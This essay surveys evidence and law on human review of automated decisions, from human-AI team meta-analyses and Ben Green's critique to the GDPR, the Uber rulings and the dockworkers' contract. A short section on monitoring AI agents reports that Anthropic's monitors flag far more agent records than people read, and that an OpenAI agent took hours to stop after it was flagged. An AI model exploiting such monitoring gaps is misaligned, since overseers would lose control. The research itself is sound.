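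Pairing a person with a machine doesn't reliably combine their strengths. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the losses were in tasks that called for a decision, which is the kind of task reviewers do.

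Most of the systems in those experiments came before generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to find newer experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.35 gap puts the average human-AI team at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

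Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and these varied widely. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Comparing a team with the human or the AI alone, whichever scored higher, is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher score may be partly luck. Even so, two largely separate sets of experiments support the same conclusion.

A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having, because they might prevent the one decision in ten thousand that would ruin somebody. Few experiments are large enough to detect that. The results suggest giving people the cases, or the parts of a case, that they handle better than the machine. Teams that divided the work did better in the 2026 analysis, although the researchers caution that the division may not be the cause.

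### Ben Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that requiring a human reviewer may do harm if reviewers often fail. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms, and found that they relied on human oversight with little evidence that people could provide it. Only seven asked for "meaningful" oversight, and none of those defined it precisely.

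Green cites evidence that human reviewers sometimes trust software too much and sometimes wrongly overrule it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and in some places they were harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score. Green acknowledges one better result, in which staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare agency overrode many of their software's errors.

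Green then argues that a reviewer's presence makes a bad system easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about the program's errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because courts have no reason to use the score unless it improves sentences, and it can do that only by changing some of them.

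Having a reviewer also gives an organization someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

Green wants an agency to justify software in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval. He says an agency that trusts a system only because somebody will correct it should improve the system or not use it. He doesn't want governments to drop human review and leave everything to software.

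Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but read the research as mixed. They cite operators who found machines' errors. They also cite a method in which the software offers a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely.

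Organizations can also stop relying on a single reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes software that transcribes and scores job interviews but transcribes some applicants less accurately than others. A reviewer who sees one applicant can ignore the score and assess that person independently. A separate team looks for patterns across applicants, and both that team and the legal compliance staff can switch the scoring off. Better training for individual reviewers can't replace the separate team, because nobody can see a pattern of discrimination in a single file.

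Strong evidence supports Green's claim that people are, on average, poor judges of algorithms. His claim that reviewers make bad systems acceptable is harder to test, because we seldom know whether an agency would have rejected the software without human reviewers. The Wisconsin ruling is his best example, because the court made the judges' discretion a condition of using the score. Both sides have little evidence from workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks.

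It is hard to draw simple rules from the evidence on explanations. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, while the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues links explanations to better performance than people achieved alone. Both findings could be true if explanations make people follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right. A reviewer who is there to catch the AI's mistakes needs something other than an explanation, such as the hospital letter.

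### One reviewer and a thousand cases

The number of cases a person has "reviewed" means little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 50 of them wrong, and that one reviewer has eight hours to check them. Reading every case leaves about 29 seconds for each. Reading only the 100 cases that the software rates as riskiest leaves almost five minutes for each, but the reviewer will miss any errors in the other 900.

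| | Read all 1,000 | Read the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 29 seconds | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| Errors among the cases read | 50 | 30 |
| Share of those errors caught | 20% | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 10 | 24 |
| Errors left | 40 | 26 |

The reviewer corrects more than twice as many errors by reading only the 100 riskiest cases as by reading every case, and may also introduce fewer new ones. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct decisions, reading every case creates 9 or 10 new errors a day, which cancels nearly all the benefit. Reading the riskiest 100, of which 70 are correct, creates fewer than one new error a day.

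But 20 of the remaining 26 errors are in the 900 cases that nobody reads because the software did not flag them as risky. If the software misreads a form that only recent immigrants use, for example, it may put all of their cases in the unread pile, and the reviewer will never learn that the form is a problem.

Whether the shorter list is the better choice depends on the ranking. If the ranking were no better than chance, the 100 cases would contain about 5 errors and the reviewer would correct 4, fewer than by reading everything. The list must contain at least 13 errors to be the better choice. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests AI agents together with their reviewers, treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure or state openly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results from this method in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but people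 had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to make them equally reliable.

The reviewer can check the ranking by reading the 90 riskiest cases each day and 10 chosen at random from the rest. This would mean at most two or three fewer corrections a day if the ranking is any good. The reviewer would find only about one error a week among the random cases, but after 50 days the organization would have checked 500 low-risk decisions and would know roughly how often they were wrong and for whom.

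A reviewer could check a sample of low-risk cases to find out whether it is safe to leave the rest unread. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies a standard statistical rule, by which the number of checks needed is about three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 low-risk decisions are wrong, the reviewer would have to check about 300 in a row without finding an error, which would take six working weeks at ten a day.

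Experts given too many cases to review don't necessarily limit themselves to a shorter list. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The imbalance can be far greater than in the example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its internal AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged records before anyone reads them. The 50 may well be the most worrying, but Anthropic has said it did not test the summarizing and human review extensively.

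### Measures an outsider could check

A regulator, union or journalist can't watch every reviewer, but can ask for figures. The easiest to get is the override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change. It means little without the system's error rate. A low override rate may just mean that the system is good, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the two rates, since someone who never overrules a machine that makes errors is not reviewing it. An outsider can estimate the error rate by having independent experts decide a random sample of cases again.

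An organization can raise its override rate by setting a quota, but reviewers can fill the quota by changing trivial details or overturning correct decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading some of the cases as well as counting them. The direction of the changes also matters. If reviewers at a benefits office only ever turn approvals into refusals, their oversight protects only the office's budget.

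A very short time per case can prove that a review was impossible, as with the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed refusals in about a second each. But staff can leave a file open during lunch, so a long time doesn't prove that anybody thought about the case. A few long cases can also hide hundreds of short ones in an average. An outsider should ask for the full spread of times and compare it with how long a competent person needs when not being timed. Records of which documents the reviewer opened would help, although reviewers who know about the records can open a document without reading it.

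An organization can test a reviewer's attention directly by slipping decisions it knows are wrong into their ordinary work, counting how many they catch, and removing any they miss before those affect anyone. Pistillo and colleagues note that American airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons on to screeners' X-ray displays, and that medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results are known only to whoever is testing them. Anthropic similarly put a dangerous command into its testers' approval requests.

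This measure is the hardest to fake, but an organization can still plant errors that are easy to spot, warn staff that a test is coming, or test only its best reviewers. Easy errors can raise the score a lot. When Lijo had an AI model check company figures, it caught 89 per cent of the errors in which one company's figure had replaced another's, but between 44 and 67 per cent of other kinds. An outsider should choose the errors, preferably from mistakes the system has made, and plant enough of them. With only ten, a reviewer who normally catches 80 per cent could easily catch anywhere from six to all ten.

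It is harder to measure what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system. An outsider could compare the pay, performance ratings and departures of reviewers who often overrule it with those of colleagues who seldom do. The comparison should account for whether their changes were right, since an employer may fairly retrain someone who keeps making mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues say that overruling the system should not harm a reviewer's career, and that reviewers should have to give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. They also suggest auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed.

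Managers can get around this without firing anyone. They can let a temporary contract run out, give a difficult reviewer dull work, or say informally what they want. Reviewers can all end up pasting in the same paragraph as their written reasons for agreeing. Former staff are often the best source on pressure from managers, if confidentiality agreements allow them to talk.

Finally, an outsider can ask who may stop the whole system, and how quickly. A reviewer who can correct one tenant's case but can't halt a program making the same mistake in hundreds of others can prevent little of the harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timed drills to test this. But a company can pass a drill by announcing it in advance and holding it on a quiet day, or by giving a junior employee a stop button they may press only with a director's authorization.

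Real incidents can help show whether a reviewer is able to change a decision. Pistillo and colleagues report one, disclosed by OpenAI, in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. An outsider should ask for a list of such stops, including who ordered each one, how long it took, and whether that person still has the job.

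## Laws and labour agreements that keep a person in the decision

Employers decide how much time, authority and job security a reviewer has, and many have little reason to be generous. Legislators, courts and unions have therefore tried to require employers to keep a person in the decision. Some of their rules protect the person a decision affects, and others protect the worker who used to make it. As of December 2026, several of the best-known rules did not yet apply.

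### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has prohibited organizations from making a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on that person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In those cases, a human might get involved only after the automated decision, and only if the person asks.

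National data protection authorities enforce the rule. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for damages.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, because one company could calculate a score and another could employ somebody to read it. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

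The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. The European court held that calculating a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, since SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

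The court therefore looked at what determined the outcome rather than at who signed the letter. It did not say how often a lender must depart from the score before the score stops counting as a decision. A bank can avoid the ruling by giving its loan officers real discretion, but it might also try having them record extra reasons for refusals they would have made anyway.

### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case in which Uber, which did have human reviewers, had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and two employees had then made the decision. Under Uber's internal rules, those employees had to consider other facts besides the software's warning.

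A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court overturned it in April 2023, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, reports that the reviewers worked in Kraków and that the court had no example of them contacting a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court ruled that three of the four dismissals were fully automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver first, and the court accepted that a person had been involved in that decision.

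This puts pressure on companies to show what their reviewers contributed. But an interview is fairly easy to arrange, and a manager can hold one after the decision has been made. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) notes that European regulators' guidance sets a higher standard, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Metikoš also criticizes the court for ruling that drivers have a right to an explanation of the algorithm only when a decision is fully automated. A company that adds a real human reviewer then owes the driver less information, even if the decision still depends mostly on the algorithm. Austria's regulator had interpreted this right more broadly.

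Enforcement has been slow. In October 2023 a court made Uber pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the Amsterdam ruling, as Eurofound records. In August 2026, acting on a separate complaint that French drivers began in 2020, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for permanently removing some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Only one GDPR fine, against Meta, has been larger, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, as EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports.

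The Dutch foundation WIE International now wants to apply Article 22 to how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a preliminary estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour as a result, losing €7,508 a year on average. The foundation's own experts produced the estimate, which also implies that about half the sample did not lose. No person could price every ride separately, so a win for the drivers would have to change the formula or the data it uses rather than add a human reviewer.

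### The AI Act's postponed duty

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly doesn't cover software that only advises. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does if the system counts as "high-risk", as many systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance do. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organization using the system to appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. National authorities will be able to fine violators up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

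The high-risk rules are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. Until the rules apply, a European bank has to obey Article 22 but not Article 14.

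Content moderation is not on the high-risk list, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. Camille Hanson, the teacher whose appeal Meta refused, could have used such a rule if it applied to her accounts.

### The Platform Work Directive

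The EU's strongest protection for people who review automated decisions is in its law on app-based work such as food delivery and taxi driving. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and to give them the authority to override the systems' decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalize these people for doing this work.

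A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. Data protection authorities will enforce these duties where they concern personal data, with fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

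Other articles deal with bargaining. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated management systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. Platforms may not process personal data to predict whether workers will organize, and they must give workers a way to talk privately with one another and with their representatives.

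Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Only four did so, according to a report the next day (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. About half of the countries without a law were debating one at the start of December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states had recently had to ask the government for a draft bill (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

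A directive requires governments to pass their own laws, so a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has done so. If an algorithm closes a courier's account this month, the courier still has to rely on Article 22 in most of the EU.

### Britain and the American states

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now fully automate most kinds of important decision without needing one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a symbolic reviewer doesn't exempt an organization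 from these safeguards.

The change saves companies the cost of reviewing decisions that nobody disputes. It also means the protection depends on people knowing their rights and having the energy to use them, and many of the patients whose insurers cut off their care lacked both the knowledge and the energy.

Several US states have passed laws on insurance denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The act covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna did of PxDx, that its software is not AI. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history. State regulators can fine insurers that break the rules.

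A clinician can still sign a refusal without reading the file. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, addresses this more directly by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. Maryland requires insurers to review their AI tools' performance at least once a quarter. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, and regulators would need the insurers' records to detect a one-second review.

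Many patients are also outside the reach of the state laws. Roughly two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage, the subject of the nH Predict lawsuit, is a federal program too. Its rules already require a doctor or similar professional to review medical denials, and since 2024 insurers have also had to consider each patient's circumstances.

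### German works councils

Laws on automated decisions mostly help people after a system is in use. German employees can intervene earlier through a works council, a body they may elect in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology that can be used for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. It therefore covers much office software, which records who did what and when, as well as cameras and time clocks.

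If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. An employer that goes ahead without agreement risks a court order to stop. Since 2021 employers have also had to consult the council when they plan to use AI, and to pay for an expert when the council needs to assess it.

These rights would have been useful against General Electric's tape-time targets or TikTok's penalties for workers whose computer mice were idle. They are weaker when the employer wants to replace people. A council can negotiate over mass redundancies and usually force the employer to compensate those who leave, but it can't veto the cuts.

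The monitoring rule also has gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. Most small German workplaces have also never elected a council.

The survey by Belloc and colleagues found more robots in European workplaces with employee representation. Councils are therefore unlikely to block new technology in general, though employers sometimes complain that they hold it back, and some projects may well have been delayed or dropped.

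### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts have won the stronger right to forbid some machines outright. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off pay talks over an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama, that checked lorries into a terminal without union labour. In October its members went on strike for three days.

The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until 30 September 2030 and raises wages by 62 per cent over six years. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, such as a crane that stacks containers by itself while a person supervises from an office, but must first agree staffing and job protections with the union. According to press reports, employers also promised at least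 one new job for each such crane they add. Arbitrators settle disputes, and the union can threaten another strike when the contract expires.

The contract keeps people at work without guaranteeing that their judgement affects decisions. A terminal could comply by employing an operator who has almost nothing to decide.

### Are automated ports more productive?

The union's position is easier to defend because automated ports are not clearly better. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that they are generally no more productive than conventional ones. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that all ten of the country's largest container ports use some automation, and that port operators, unions and others described mixed effects on performance, safety and jobs.

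A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey helps to explain why companies automate anyway. Operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15 to 35 per cent, but productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 per cent. A port can therefore make more money while it handles ships more slowly. Some of the saving is a real gain, because the work takes fewer people and frees the others to do something else, but some of it is lost pay above what dockworkers could earn elsewhere.

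Researchers disagree about how automation affects jobs, even at the same ports. A 2022 study for West Coast employers found that dockworkers' paid hours at two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had grown by 31.5 per cent since 2015, compared with 13.9 per cent at the other terminals there, because the automated ones handled more cargo. A study for the dockworkers' union in the same year estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. Both could be right, since a terminal can gain work from its neighbours and still need fewer people per container.

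Ports also differ in size, location, land prices and rail links, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of automation. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that automation reliably speeds up a port, but it doesn't show that a ban is harmless at a crowded terminal where automatic stacking would make room for more cargo.

### Which remedy suits which motive

A duty to appoint a reviewer helps when an organization has removed people carelessly or to save a little money, but it does little when managers want control and intend to discipline the reviewer too. naviHealth already had coordinators and doctors, but it measured the coordinators against the software's estimates, so a law requiring it to employ more of them would have changed little. The Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers addresses the problem better, as does a reviewer the company doesn't employ, like the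 one who made Cigna pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test.

To discourage blame shifting, the law should keep the firm liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A company that must pay for a bad decision regardless of who or what made it gains less by blaming a machine or a powerless employee. Doing so may still help its reputation, and courts can do little about that.

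When an employer automates decisions to weaken workers' bargaining power, the natural remedy is a right to bargain before the automation is introduced. TikTok's moderators may eventually win compensation, but by then their department will have been closed for a long time. If TikTok had been required to negotiate first, and a court could have halted the change in the meantime, it would have been harder to use the closure to avoid a union. TikTok could still have made its case for the technology.

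An organization that says it is automating decisions for efficiency needs evidence that the software is accurate. If software makes fewer mistakes than people, including in rare and difficult cases, requiring a person to approve each decision can make the decisions worse. Regulators could ask for independent tests and allow full automation where the results justify it. Maryland's quarterly reviews are a modest step in that direction, although the insurers conduct them themselves.

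The uniformity motive is mostly legitimate, and the only safeguards it needs are published criteria and a way to argue for an exception. Signalling is a matter for securities law. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

Most organizations have several motives at once, and a regulator will rarely know how much each one matters. This is a reason to prefer rules that work whatever the motive, such as liability and independent testing, over rules that require proof of what managers wanted.

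### The case against such rules

Human review costs money, and customers pay much of it. If the law demands a thorough review before each refusal, an insurer may go back to paying for cheap tests without review, as Cigna did before PxDx, and raise its premiums. Healthy members will pay part of that increase, which may be a fair price for protecting patients.

Waiting for a person to decide can be dangerous as well as expensive. Suppose a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver has assaulted her. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the decision even if the suspension is only temporary. A large company can keep staff on duty all night, but a small one may have to either break the law or leave the driver on the road until a staff member is available.

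People also decide similar cases differently, and the car lender's underwriters did worst near cut-offs where their own interests were most likely to interfere. A right to human review can help articulate and persistent people and disadvantage those who accept the first answer. Companies could reduce this unfairness by applying what they learn from successful appeals to everyone in the same position, but Article 22 gives rights only to the individual.

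The most serious objection to the dockworkers' contract is that people outside the talks, such as importers and shoppers, pay for the ban but had no vote on it. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's reasoning, the ban saves resources when a machine would cost more than the value of what the workers could produce elsewhere, and wastes them when it would cost less. The contract bans fully automated equipment in both cases.

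In 1960 the Pacific coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery and looser work rules in return for employers paying about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The public got faster ports, and registered dockworkers received a share of the savings. The fund did not cover casual workers or the people who would have been hired in later years.
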